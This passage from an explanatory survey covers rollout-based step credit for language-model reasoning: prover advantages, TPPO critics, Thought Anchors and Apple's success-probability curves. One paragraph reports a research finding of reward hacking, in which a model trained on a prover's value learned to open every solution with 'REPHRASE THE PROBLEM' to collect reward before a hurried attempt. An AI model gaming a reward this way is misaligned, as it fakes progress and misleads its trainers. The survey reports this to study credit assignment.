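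The researchers then used the effective reward to train the two smaller models. Accuracy rose by 11 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15 points for the 9-billion-parameter one. Both gains were more than 7 points larger than those from training on outcomes alone. Training with the effective reward also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the updates. The smallest model was the best prover for both, although the models in training overtook it within a few updates.

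Training on outcomes alone also narrowed the range of solutions that the smaller model tried. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the model was less likely to find a correct answer than it had been before reinforcement learning. The model trained with a prover didn't have this problem. Setlur and colleagues explain that outcome rewards discourage every step of a failed solution, while the prover's advantages still reward the steps that made progress.

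A further experiment rewarded steps with a strong prover's value instead of its advantage. The model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", followed by a hurried attempt that was often wrong. A strong prover nearly always succeeds after a restatement, so the restatement earned a reward for its high value even though its advantage is about zero.

### How a score depends on the completer

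The provers in the table assign different advantages to the same useful step: +0.01, +0.10, +0.11 and 0.00. None of these is the step's true score, because the score always depends on the model that continues the step and on that model's sampling settings. Bachmann and colleagues later studied this dependence by passing partial solutions from one model to another.

The completer can also change during training. VinePPO takes its rollouts from the model being trained, so a plan that gets high credit early on may get none once the model writes it every time. With a fixed prover, the scores don't change, but they gradually stop applying to the model that writes the steps.

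The choice of completer therefore depends on how the score will be used. A prover's rollouts may guide training better, but they don't explain the behaviour of the model that wrote the trace. Zhang proposes a standard card on which researchers would state the unit they score, what they compare it with, and which model continues the text.

### Rollouts as a check on a critic

By 2026 some researchers were using rollouts to test value networks, also called critics, instead of replacing them. In *TPPO* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues, a different team from Math-Shepherd's, took solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters at five stages of PPO training. They sampled 128 rollouts from each of nine points in every solution, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. They then tested whether the critic at least predicted the direction of the change in value between neighbouring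 points.

The critic did no better than chance at predicting whether the value would rise or fall. It was right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. In one chain of thought, the model wrongly claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution, and the value fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

Wang and colleagues designed a critic that keeps a running total of changes. Suppose $R = 1$ means that the solution ends in the right answer. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

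$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}.$$

The slip in the worked example lowers the value from 0.75 to 0.30, so the odds of success fall from 3 to 3/7, a factor of seven. According to the formula, the slip is seven times as common at that point in solutions that fail as in solutions that succeed. A step's score can therefore also be read as evidence about how the solution will end. A standard critic predicts each value separately. The new critic, called TPPO like the training method, outputs one change per token, adds up the changes and converts the total into a value. It learns from final outcomes, so training needs no rollouts.

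On seven mathematics benchmarks, this method raised average accuracy over PPO from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The critic's accuracy at predicting whether value rose or fell improved much less. When the researchers trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed model with the same loss function, the new critic was right 52.7% of the time and the standard one 50.7%. Counting only changes larger than their estimated sampling error raised these figures to just 53.9% and 51.1%, so noise in the rollouts doesn't explain the poor results.

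The gain in accuracy probably comes from better predictions of the value. PPO's credit here is the final reward minus the predicted value, so the level of the prediction matters as well as its changes. Over the last four stages, the sign of the new critic's credit agreed with the rollouts 15 to 20 points more often than the sign of PPO's credit did. Better training results are therefore weak evidence that a critic can tell which step helped, and rollouts are still the reference for that question.

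### Credit without rollouts

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, object to rollouts for two reasons. First, a preparatory step may not raise the chance of success until later, so a score based on progress can undervalue it. Second, when researchers alter a step and let the model continue, the model may correct for the change or find another route, which hides the step's influence.

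Their alternative changes the model and leaves the text alone. To score a step, they fine-tune a copy of the model so that it becomes unlikely to write that step after the same prefix, while holding its behaviour on other text as steady as possible. They then cut the trace off just before the step and have the original model answer at once. If $a_n$ is this forced answer, $h_n$ is the prefix, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the step's credit is

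$$c_n = \left|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{altered}}(a_n \mid h_n)\,\right|.$$

Unlike advantage, this score ignores whether the answer is right, and taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect. The models also answer without the step in the text, so the score assumes that the model has already begun to prepare the step internally and uses that preparation when it answers early.

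Li and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces. At high deletion rates, the model kept more of its accuracy than when they chose steps by attention or uncertainty. Copies of the model that had unlearned high-scoring steps did about as well on unrelated problems as copies that had unlearned low-scoring ones, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the difference. The deletion test didn't include rollout scores, so it doesn't show that the new method is better than they are at recognising preparatory steps.

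Fine-tuning a copy of the model for every step takes a lot of compute. For training, the researchers scored 1,000 correct traces, labelled the top 40% of steps as important, and taught a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. They then reduced the reward for unimportant steps in correct solutions and removed the penalty for important steps in solutions that were too long. The trained models used up to 62% fewer tokens, and their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by up to 8.4 points.

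### Whether re-fed text restores the model's state

Every rollout method relies on the assumption that feeding a prefix back to the model restores its earlier state. Zhang warns that this is only approximately true. As a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for each earlier token. When the model reads the same text again, the software recomputes those results in larger batches, and rounding can differ slightly. The resulting change in a probability can change which token the software draws, and the rest of the solution may then differ.

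*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It compared single-token scores from re-fed text with those from the stored state, using four continuations each. The scores disagreed in 33.8% of 636 cases. Repeating the run from the stored state changed the result in 15.1% of cases, so re-feeding accounts for about 19 percentage points of the disagreement. Tokens switched between helpful and harmful less often, in 3.9% of cases with re-fed text and 1.1% with the stored state.

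These figures matter most for claims about what would have happened at an exact point in a particular run, and less for averages over many rollouts, because they don't show that re-feeding makes success more or less likely overall. With four continuations, sampling error alone can be as large as 0.25. Zhang recommends that researchers state whether they re-fed the text or resumed the stored state, and that they repeat nominally identical runs to measure how much the scores vary.

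## Thought Anchors and the sentences that change the answer

Rollouts can also help explain a trace after the model has finished it. In June 2025, Bogdan and colleagues used them to look for "thought anchors", sentences that guide the rest of the reasoning and largely determine the answer. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned to reason at length from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They selected ten MATH problems, took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer for each, and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence of these 20 traces.

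### Three measures of importance

The study compares three measures. Each one asks how far the model's final answers shift when a sentence joins the trace, and each expresses the shift as a KL divergence. If $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ without and with the sentence, the divergence is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

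| Measure | Formula | Answers without the sentence | Answers with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer importance | $D(F_{\text{before}} \,\|\, F_{\text{after}})$ | Forced answers just before it | Forced answers just after it |
| Resampling importance | $D(P_{\text{before}} \,\|\, P_{\text{after}})$ | All rollouts from just before it | Rollouts from just after it |
| Counterfactual importance | $D(P_{\text{other}} \,\|\, P_{\text{after}})$ | Rollouts from just before it that replace it with a sentence of different meaning | Rollouts from just after it |

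Forced answers take little compute, because the model writes no further reasoning, and some earlier studies relied on them. But they show a sentence's effect only if the sentence changes the answer the model could give immediately. Resampling lets the model continue from before and after the sentence, so it can also show the effect of a sentence that starts useful reasoning.

Resampling runs into trouble where the model has little choice about what to write. In rollouts that start before the sentence, the model may write the same thing again in other words, which makes the two distributions look alike. Let $\pi$ be the probability that this happens, and assume that sentences with the same meaning lead to the same answers. Then

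$$P_{\text{before}} = \pi P_{\text{after}} + (1-\pi) P_{\text{other}}, \qquad D(P_{\text{before}} \,\|\, P_{\text{after}}) \leq (1-\pi)\, D(P_{\text{other}} \,\|\, P_{\text{after}}).$$

The inequality holds because KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. Suppose the model repeats the sentence 90% of the time. With the sentence, 90% of rollouts reach the answer 19 and 10% reach 20. With a different sentence, 30% reach 19 and 70% reach 20. Counterfactual importance is then 1.03 nats, and resampling importance is 0.02 nats. Under these assumptions, resampling cannot give a sentence a higher score than the counterfactual measure does, although the paper's appendix suggests that it may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat.

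The researchers use a small model to decide which replacements differ in meaning. It turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar content close together. A replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, regardless of how many actually differ in meaning.

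This kind of filter works better when the replacement sentence changes the plan than when it changes only a digit. In the worked example about multiples of 3 and 5, the incorrect and correct sentences differ only in whether they give 5 or 6 multiples of 15. Their embeddings would probably be close, so the filter would discard the correct replacement. The filter also checks only the replacement sentence, but *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that models often restate the removed content later.

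### The number of bits in 66666

One of the ten problems is to find how many bits, or binary digits, the base-16 number 66666 has in base 2. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, which makes 20, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. The table follows the model's trace, with sentences numbered from 0.

| Sentences | What the model does |
|---|---|
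| 0–11 | Counts five digits, multiplies by 4 and settles on 20 bits |
| 12 | Decides to check the answer, and mentions a possible leading zero |
| 13 | Proposes to convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there |
| 14–33 | Carries out the conversion and gets 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Places this between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and gets 19 bits |
| 42–63 | Notices the conflict with 20 and repeats the calculation |
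| 64–73 | Considers leading zeros as the explanation, but still wavers between 19 and 20 |

In the rollouts, the value falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The value has not yet recovered at sentence 12, though a reader might have picked that sentence because it mentions the leading zero, the reason 20 is wrong.

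The paper prints five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that gave the first digit as 0110, with the leading zero. Of the two that succeeded, one proposed converting the number to decimal first and the other proposed converting it step by step. The decimal proposal restates sentence 13, so a perfect filter would remove it from the comparison.

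Forced answers don't reveal the turn at sentence 13. The sentence contains no result, and the only answer in the trace at that point is 20, so a model that has to answer immediately has no new result to use. The decimal value first appears in sentence 32 and the answer of 19 bits in sentence 41. Forced answers measure when the model could state the answer, so this later computation can get the credit. With rollouts, the credit goes to the decision to carry out the computation, because they measure when the model became likely to reach the answer.

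Bogdan and colleagues overstate the effect of sentence 13 when they write, in an online summary of the paper, that it determines the contents of everything after it. The model went back to 20 several times after it had found 19, and all of the rollouts reached the right answer only after sentence 73.

### Forking Paths and the choice of sentences

The method closely resembles that of *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), in which Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues resampled text at individual tokens to find forks, where a different token would lead to a different outcome. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but note that they resample whole sentences and study models that reason at length before answering.

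Scoring sentences takes far fewer rollouts than scoring tokens. Sentences also have recognisable functions, so the researchers can study which kinds of sentence matter, which is hard to do with tokens.

The type of model may matter more. On difficult questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with reasoning training wrote about ten times as many sentences as the ordinary version told to think step by step. Longer text leaves more room to correct an error, as the recovery from 20 to 19 shows, so an unlucky token may have less effect on the final answer. The researchers suspect that reasoning models also organise their text more around plans, but they say they have no evidence for this and should test it. They also say that the paper does not formally examine error correction.

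### Planning, doubt and computation

Thought Anchors uses GPT-4o to label each sentence by its function. The table lists six of the eight types, with each type's share of all sentences and its rank by average counterfactual importance.

| Type | Function | Share of sentences | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Algebra and arithmetic | 32.7% | Low |
| Fact retrieval | Recalling formulas or details of the problem | 20.1% | Low |
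| Plan generation | Deciding what to do next | 15.5% | High |
| Uncertainty management | Expressing doubt or going back | 14.0% | High |
| Problem setup | Restating the problem | 2.4% | Moderate to high |
| Final answer emission | Stating the answer | 0.7% | Lowest |

Self-checking sentences, which verify earlier work, also scored low. The researchers repeated the experiment on the same problems with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model from another family. Planning and uncertainty management again ranked above computation and fact retrieval.

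The most likely explanation is that the model's choice of method is harder to predict than the arithmetic that follows. When the researchers resampled planning and uncertainty sentences, the model often wrote something different, while computation sentences tended to change little. The finding is therefore about where the reasoning could have gone differently, and it doesn't mean that computation is unnecessary.

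The averages also don't reflect how common each type of sentence is. These traces contain more than twice as many computation sentences as planning sentences, so even if a planning sentence were twice as important as a computation sentence, the computation sentences would have a slightly higher combined score.

Position could account for part of the ranking. Problem setup comes at the start, and final-answer sentences come near the end, when little is left to decide. Planning and uncertainty sentences appear throughout, so position explains less of their ranking.

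The labels may not always be right. In the base-16 trace, GPT-4o labelled sentence 66, where the model guesses that leading zeros don't count, as planning, although it reads more like an explanation. A high score for planning may therefore partly reflect moments of insight. The labels aren't arbitrary, though, since a simple classifier could predict them fairly well from the model's internal activity alone, with an average F1 score of 0.71 across the eight types.

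### Links between sentences

Rollouts can also show how one sentence affects a later one. The researchers compare how often the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when the model keeps the earlier sentence and when it resamples it:

$$I(i \to j) = P(j \text{ appears} \mid i \text{ kept}) - P(j \text{ appears} \mid i \text{ resampled}).$$

One problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. The correct answer is 90, but in one trace the model counts 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, and answers 89. Reaching 89 for the first time raises by 0.24 the chance that the model will call the difference surprisingly large. That remark raises by 0.32 the chance that it will go through every step again.

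Late in the trace, the model decides to recount the 4s in the hundreds place, where it had made no mistake. This decision raises the chance of the closing answer sentence by 0.41. By this measure, the recheck was one of the more influential steps in the trace and helped lead the model to a wrong answer. The figure is uncertain because the similarity test might also match a closing sentence that gave a different number.

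A later version of Thought Anchors adds that such links can help predict how difficult a problem is and how sequential or diffuse the reasoning is in different subjects.

### Agreement with attention

The researchers also looked for thought anchors in the model's attention heads, small units that each weight the earlier tokens in their own way. For every head, they measured how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out its four nearest neighbours. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a handful of sentences.

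Receiver heads tend to give more attention to planning and uncertainty sentences, which also tend to score highly in rollouts. The two measures agree much less on individual sentences. The attention a sentence received had an average correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by rollouts. The correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces, so it is probably real, but at 0.22 one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Effects on later sentences may also differ from effects on the answer. Attention had a correlation of 0.19 with the effect of masking all attention to a sentence, though masking gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes.

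The base-16 trace shows how the measures can differ. Thought Anchors gives six examples of sentences that receive high attention, such as those that begin the decimal computation and identify the conflict with 20, but sentence 13 is not among them. Receiver heads seem to pick out sentences that begin calculations or give their results, whereas rollouts pick out the point where the model might have taken a different approach.

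The researchers acknowledge that attention scores also depend on position. A later sentence competes with more sentences for attention, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, and these effects may not cancel out.

Disabling receiver heads gives more direct evidence that they matter. The researchers disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads on 32 problems, which it normally solved 64% of the time. Accuracy fell to 28% when they disabled receiver heads and to 37% when they disabled other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads seem to contribute more to the reasoning than other heads, but the difference is modest and appeared only when a large share of the heads was disabled.

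### Divergence and advantage

In 2026, Du and colleagues argued that advantage measures importance better than KL divergence, partly because KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence makes the correct answer more or less likely. The table shows three ways a sentence might change the distribution of answers.

| Change when the sentence joins the trace | KL divergence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
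| Right answer rises from 0.3 to 0.7, one wrong answer falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.34 nats | +0.40 |
| Right answer falls from 0.7 to 0.3, one wrong answer rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.34 nats | −0.40 |
| Two wrong answers swap shares of 0.5 and 0.1, right answer stays at 0.4 | 0.64 nats | 0.00 |

A helpful sentence and a harmful one have the same divergence, and the sentence with the highest divergence doesn't affect the chance of success.

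Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Explaining why the model gave one wrong answer and not another requires a measure that detects shifts between wrong answers. Divergence and self-advantage both do this, but self-advantage also has a sign. If the trace ended in the answer whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the sentence has a self-advantage of +0.40. Divergence is more useful when no single answer is of special interest, but it can't support a claim that a sentence helped. Bogdan and colleagues blur this distinction in their summary by describing importance as a change in average accuracy. In the paper they also plot accuracy because they consider it more intuitive.

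The two measures constrain each other in one direction. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, the advantage $A$ and the resampling importance $D$ of the same sentence satisfy

$$|A| \leq \sqrt{D/2}.$$

A sentence with a divergence below 0.02 therefore can't change the chance of success by more than 0.1. But a high divergence doesn't guarantee a large advantage, as the swap shows.

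Noise makes small divergences hard to interpret. Sampling error is as likely to lower an estimated advantage as to raise it, but a divergence can't fall below zero, so noise pushes it up. If a sentence has no effect, $k$ answers are possible, and the two samples contain $m$ and $n$ rollouts, the measured divergence will on average be about

$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

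With three possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, the expected divergence from noise alone is 0.02, as large as the smallest true divergence that a change of 0.1 in the success rate could produce. The filter makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer samples. If only ten replacements pass, the expected divergence from noise rises to about 0.11, although the formula is only approximate for small samples.

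Du and colleagues raise the related objection that the counterfactual measure becomes unreliable where the model is nearly certain what to write. If the model writes a sentence with the same meaning 95% of the time, 100 rollouts leave about five usable replacements, and a success rate estimated from five rollouts can have a standard error of 0.22. Collecting 50 replacements would take about 1,000 rollouts for that sentence alone. Bogdan and colleagues themselves warn about sentences with fewer than ten usable replacements. Since computation sentences tend to have fewer replacements, noise should inflate their scores more than those of planning sentences. Computation sentences still rank lower, so that ranking is somewhat less likely to be a result of noise.

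Advantage needs no filter, but its comparison includes cases where the model writes the same sentence again. A step that the model writes with probability $\pi$ can therefore have an advantage of at most $1 - \pi$ in size. Du and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1, so a step that the model would write more than 90% of the time can't count as consequential, even if the solution would fail without it. They accept this because they want to measure what a step adds to the model's usual behaviour. Counterfactual importance is closer to a measure of necessity, but it has the fewest samples for steps that are nearly certain.

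### Rankings by advantage

Du and colleagues used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to sort steps into the same eight types, plus one for formatting. They then calculated what share of the steps in each type were consequential, as measured by self-advantage. Their main results come from Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K and two sets of exam problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Study and model | Traces | Types that ranked highest |
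|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Right and wrong answers | Planning, uncertainty management |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off | Right answers | Uncertainty management, self-checking |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off | Wrong answers | Final answer |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on | Right answers | Computation, uncertainty management |
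| Du and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on | Wrong answers | Final answer, followed by several other types |

Uncertainty management ranks high for right answers in both studies, so it is the most robust part of the original finding. Planning ranks near the top only in the original study. Self-checking ranks low in one study and high in the other, but the model with thinking off wrote few self-checking steps, so its figure is less certain.

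The largest reversal is in final answers, which rank lowest in importance in the first study but highest among the wrong answers in the second. Du and colleagues suggest that the model with thinking off often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. Its rollouts would be spread over many answers until then, so committing to one produces a large self-advantage. Stating the answer changes almost nothing in a long trace that has already settled on it.

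With thinking on, uncertainty management still ranked first on both AIME sets, and computation ranked first only on GSM8K. The high average for computation therefore comes partly from the easiest of the three datasets, so the result is less of a contradiction than it looks. A small model might also make more arithmetic mistakes, which would make its calculations less predictable. But size can't be the whole explanation, because computation didn't rank first for the same small model with thinking off. With thinking off, the ranking stayed largely the same from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, except on GSM8K.

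The studies also use different measures. One averages a divergence over sentences, while the other splits traces at blank lines and counts the steps where a change passes a threshold. The second study also requires the change to fall on exactly one step, which excluded about a quarter of the changes that were large enough. This count could easily miss a plan that takes effect over several paragraphs, which may be one reason planning ranks lower in that study. Neither study applied both measures to the same traces, so the effect of the measure can't be separated from the effects of the model, the problems and the size of the steps.

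## Apple's study of success probability along competition solutions

Thought Anchors ranks the individual sentences of a trace. In a February 2026 study, Bachmann and colleagues looked at how the value changes over a whole trace, and found that successful solutions often don't move steadily towards the right answer.

They used two sizes each of three open models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, and Qwen3, the last of which reasons at length before answering. The main analysis uses problems from AIME, an American competition. For the main statistics, each model wrote 128 solutions to each of the 30 problems from 2024. They kept the solutions with right answers and left out problems that the model always solved. They cut each remaining solution into a fixed number of pieces (the paper gives both 15 and 20) and sampled 128 rollouts from each boundary. With 20 pieces, and rollouts half as long as the solution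 on average, a curve takes about 1,280 times as many tokens as the solution itself.

The researchers subtracted the length of the prefix from the limit of 32,000 tokens, so that a rollout from a late prefix wouldn't do better simply because the model got more tokens in total. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing a trace with starting again on the same total budget, and concludes that most apparent turning points within traces are artifacts of the budget. This objection has less force against the Apple study, because the first point of each curve is already a fresh start with the same total limit.

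### Why the average rises along correct traces

Bachmann and colleagues use Bayes' rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that, among traces that end in the right answer, the average value never falls as the trace grows. A shorter proof also shows how much the average rises.

Take one problem. Let $V_t$ be the value before step $t$, $A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$ the advantage of that step, and $R$ the outcome, 1 or 0. Advantage averages to zero over the steps that the model might write after any prefix, and mathematicians call a sequence of values with this property a martingale. Among traces that share a prefix with value $V_t$, a fraction $V_t$ succeed, and so

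$$\mathbb{E}[V_t \mid R = 1] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V_t R]}{P(R = 1)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V_t^2]}{V_1}.$$

The average along correct traces therefore depends on the mean square of the value over all traces. That mean square cannot fall, because

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}^2] = \mathbb{E}[(V_t + A_t)^2] = \mathbb{E}[V_t^2] + \mathbb{E}[A_t^2].$$

The cross term $2\,\mathbb{E}[V_t A_t]$ is zero because $A_t$ averages to zero whatever $V_t$ is. Combining the two lines gives

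$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid R = 1] - \mathbb{E}[V_t \mid R = 1] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_t^2]}{V_1} \geq 0.$$

By the same argument, the average value along wrong traces never rises.

In the worked example about multiples of 3 and 5, the value after the plan was 0.75. The model then wrote the correct counts 60% of the time, the slip 20% and a vaguer step 20%, which led to values of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60 respectively. Of the traces that succeed from this point, 76% contain the correct counts, 8% the slip and 16% the vaguer step. Their average value rises from 0.75 to 0.842, but the value falls in 24% of them.

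The theorem concerns an average over many traces, so a single correct trace can lose most of its value and recover any number of times without contradicting it. Bachmann and colleagues blur the distinction between the average and a single trace when they say that the theorem leads one to expect smooth, rising curves, and that the drops they observed go against it.

### Insights, tangents and late spikes

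The researchers name four patterns in the curves. An insight is a sharp rise when the model completes a conceptually difficult step, and a jump is a sharp rise at a step that looks trivial. A tangent is a passage that may look promising but lowers the value. In a trace with a late spike, the value stays near zero until the very end. The table gives their numerical tests and the lowest and highest shares among the six models.

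| Pattern | Test | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Value rises by at least 40 points between neighbouring boundaries, not counting the last two steps | 36–62% | 19–30% |
| Tangent | Value falls by at least 30 points over any stretch | 5–41% | 11–40% |
| Late spike | Value is below 5% at the second-to-last step | 0–20% | 1–2% |
| Monotone curve | Value never falls by more than 10 points between neighbouring boundaries | 15–45% | 30–45% |

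The first row counts both insights and jumps, because only a reader can tell them apart. Bachmann and colleagues take this row as a sign that difficulty is concentrated in a few key steps, much as it is for people. The numbers are better evidence of the concentration than of the similarity to people, since some of the key steps may be ones that no person would find hard.

A trace's value can rise by 40 points only from 0.60 or below. This probably explains part of the difference between the two columns, because the models solve MATH500 problems more often and their curves on those problems tend to start higher.

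The paper also says that tangents are more common in reasoning models. This is true on MATH500, where 35% and 40% of the Qwen3 models' traces had tangents, compared with 11% to 23% for the other models. On AIME, the model family seems to matter more than whether it is a reasoning model. The larger Qwen3 model had tangents in 18% of its traces, while the two Llama models, which don't reason at length, had them in 33% and 40%.

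Sampling error affects the last row most. With 128 rollouts per boundary, the standard error of a difference is about 0.06 when values are near 0.5, so noise could plausibly produce a fall of 10 points but is very unlikely to produce a rise of 40. If the true value stayed at 0.5 throughout, noise alone would make the curve fail the monotone test more than half the time. If it stayed at 0.1, this would happen less than a tenth of the time. The true share of monotone curves is therefore probably higher than the table shows, and the gap depends on how many traces spend a long time at middling values. Du and colleagues use a more cautious test when they sort curves by shape. With 50 rollouts, they call a value high only if the estimate is at least 0.64, which puts its 95% confidence interval above 0.5.

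On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the three models tested had monotone curves in 42% to 73% of traces and almost no late spikes.

### The box problem

Bachmann and colleagues annotated individual traces to connect the curves with the text, mostly using the Qwen2.5 models because their solutions are short. One trace is about the smallest sphere that can hold any box in a family. The details match Problem 15 of the 2024 AIME I, in which every box has a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. The task is to write $r^2$ as a fraction in lowest terms, where $r$ is the sphere's radius, and add the numerator and denominator.

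If the sides are $x$, $y$ and $z$, then $xy + yz + zx = 27$ and $xyz = 23$. The sphere must be as wide as the longest diagonal, so

$$r^2 = \max \frac{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}{4}.$$

*2024 AIME I Problem 15*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, gives a full solution. The maximum occurs when two sides are equal, which reduces the conditions to the cubic $x^3 - 27x + 46 = 0$. The root $x = 2$ makes the third side 23/4, so $r^2 = 657/64$ and the answer is 721.

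The trace, by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, has five parts:

1. The model expresses the radius in terms of the sides and sets up the optimisation. The value rises steadily.
2. It tries the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The value drops sharply.
3. It notices that the problem is symmetric and sets $x = y$. The value recovers.
4. It finds the root of the cubic, and the value rises again.
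5. It carries out a simple piece of arithmetic, and the value jumps.

The inequality in the second part is true but doesn't help. Applied to the squares of the sides, for example, it shows that their sum is at least 24.3. The sum ranges from about 32.7 to 41.1 for these boxes, and solving the problem requires the maximum. The bound would be exact only for a cube, and a cube with a volume of 23 has a surface area of about 48.5, not 54.

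This step has a strongly negative advantage, even though a grader checking for correctness would have no reason to mark it down. In this trace the model abandoned the inequality and then solved the problem, but many of the rollouts that started just after the step failed to solve it.

The jump in the fifth part is harder to explain, because the model reliably performs more difficult arithmetic just before it. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the jump to a quirk of this model. In another trace, the model has to write 2024 as a sum of distinct powers of 2. The value stays flat while the model derives the central equation, rises when it states that the binary digits give the exponents, and rises again at the word "corresponding". When the researchers looked at continuations without that word, the model did needless calculations and got the exponents wrong. They suggest that the word leads the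 model to state the values it has already found.

### The walking problem

A second annotated trace solves the first problem of the same exam, which Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems* reproduces. Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop for $t$ minutes. Including the stop, the outing takes 4 hours if she walks at $s$ kilometres per hour, and 2 hours and 24 minutes at $s + 2$. The question is how many minutes it takes at $s + \tfrac{1}{2}$.

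Subtracting one equation from the other removes the coffee stop and leaves

$$\frac{9}{s} - \frac{9}{s+2} = 1.6,$$

which gives $s = 2.5$. The walk then takes 3.6 of the 4 hours, so the stop lasts 24 minutes. At 3 kilometres per hour the walk takes 180 minutes, and the answer is 204.

For a person, the hard part is setting up the equations and solving for $s$. In the trace, the value rises only slightly during those steps. Most of the rise comes afterwards, when the model substitutes $s$ back, finds $t$ and adds up the times. One plausible source of error is that $t$ is in minutes while the other quantities are in hours.

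Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't struggle with the first part, but the small rise alone isn't enough to show this. Suppose a model gets the first part right half of the time and the second part right 20% of the time, and any mistake leads to a wrong answer. Giving the model a correct first part would then raise its success probability by only 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20%, even though it gets that part wrong half of the time on its own.

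| Point in the trace | Value | Advantage of the part just completed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | |
| After finding $s$ | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| After the final answer | 1.00 | +0.80 |

The first part scores only +0.10, although the model fails it half of the time. An early part scores low if a harder one follows, because most rollouts still fail after it. The ratio of the two values, 0.10 / 0.20, equals the model's 50% chance of completing the first part, so ratios are a better guide to how hard each part is for the model. Even two equally hard parts get different scores. If the model completes each half of the time, the value rises from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1.00, and only the second rise is large enough to count as an insight under the researchers' test.

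### Lucky guesses

In some traces, the reasoning is unrelated to the answer. The smallest Qwen2.5 model wrote a long solution that looked relevant, then gave the correct answer, 80, without deriving it. The smallest Qwen3 model did something similar and wrote that its answer was a guess that seemed likely. The curves for these traces stay flat until the end because most rollouts finish with a different, wrong guess.

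All AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in 1,000 attempts. A model that can rule out implausible numbers will do better. Lucky guesses inflate pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, which researchers use to measure the most a model can do. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of a lucky guess, the problem has a 72% chance of counting as solved within 128 attempts, even if the model never works out the answer. When Bachmann and colleagues discounted traces with late spikes on AIME 2025, the pass@k scores of both Qwen2.5 models fell substantially. The flawed solutions in ProcessBench raise a related difficulty, though they at least contain an attempted argument.

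A late spike is a useful warning sign of a guess, but not proof. If the hardest calculation comes last, as in the walking problem, a solution reached without guessing can also have a value below 5% shortly before it ends. The test can also miss guesses, because a model that guesses the right number in one rollout out of ten will have a value of about 10%, which is above the threshold. For this reason, the researchers raised the threshold to 25% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, and late spikes appeared in 18% to 19% of traces.

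Late spikes can be common among correct traces only on problems that a model rarely solves. Once a trace's value has fallen to 0.05, only one continuation in 20 succeeds, so most of these traces end up wrong. On a problem that a model solves half of the time, they can make up at most about 5% of its correct traces. This fits the low rates of late spikes on MATH500.

### Traces without detours

Since ordinary traces contain so many drops, the researchers tried to construct traces that avoid them. Starting from the problem, the model writes several candidates for the next piece, all of a fixed length. The software estimates the value after each candidate and keeps the best one. This repeats until the model gives an answer. The resulting traces are shorter, and their curves rise almost throughout.

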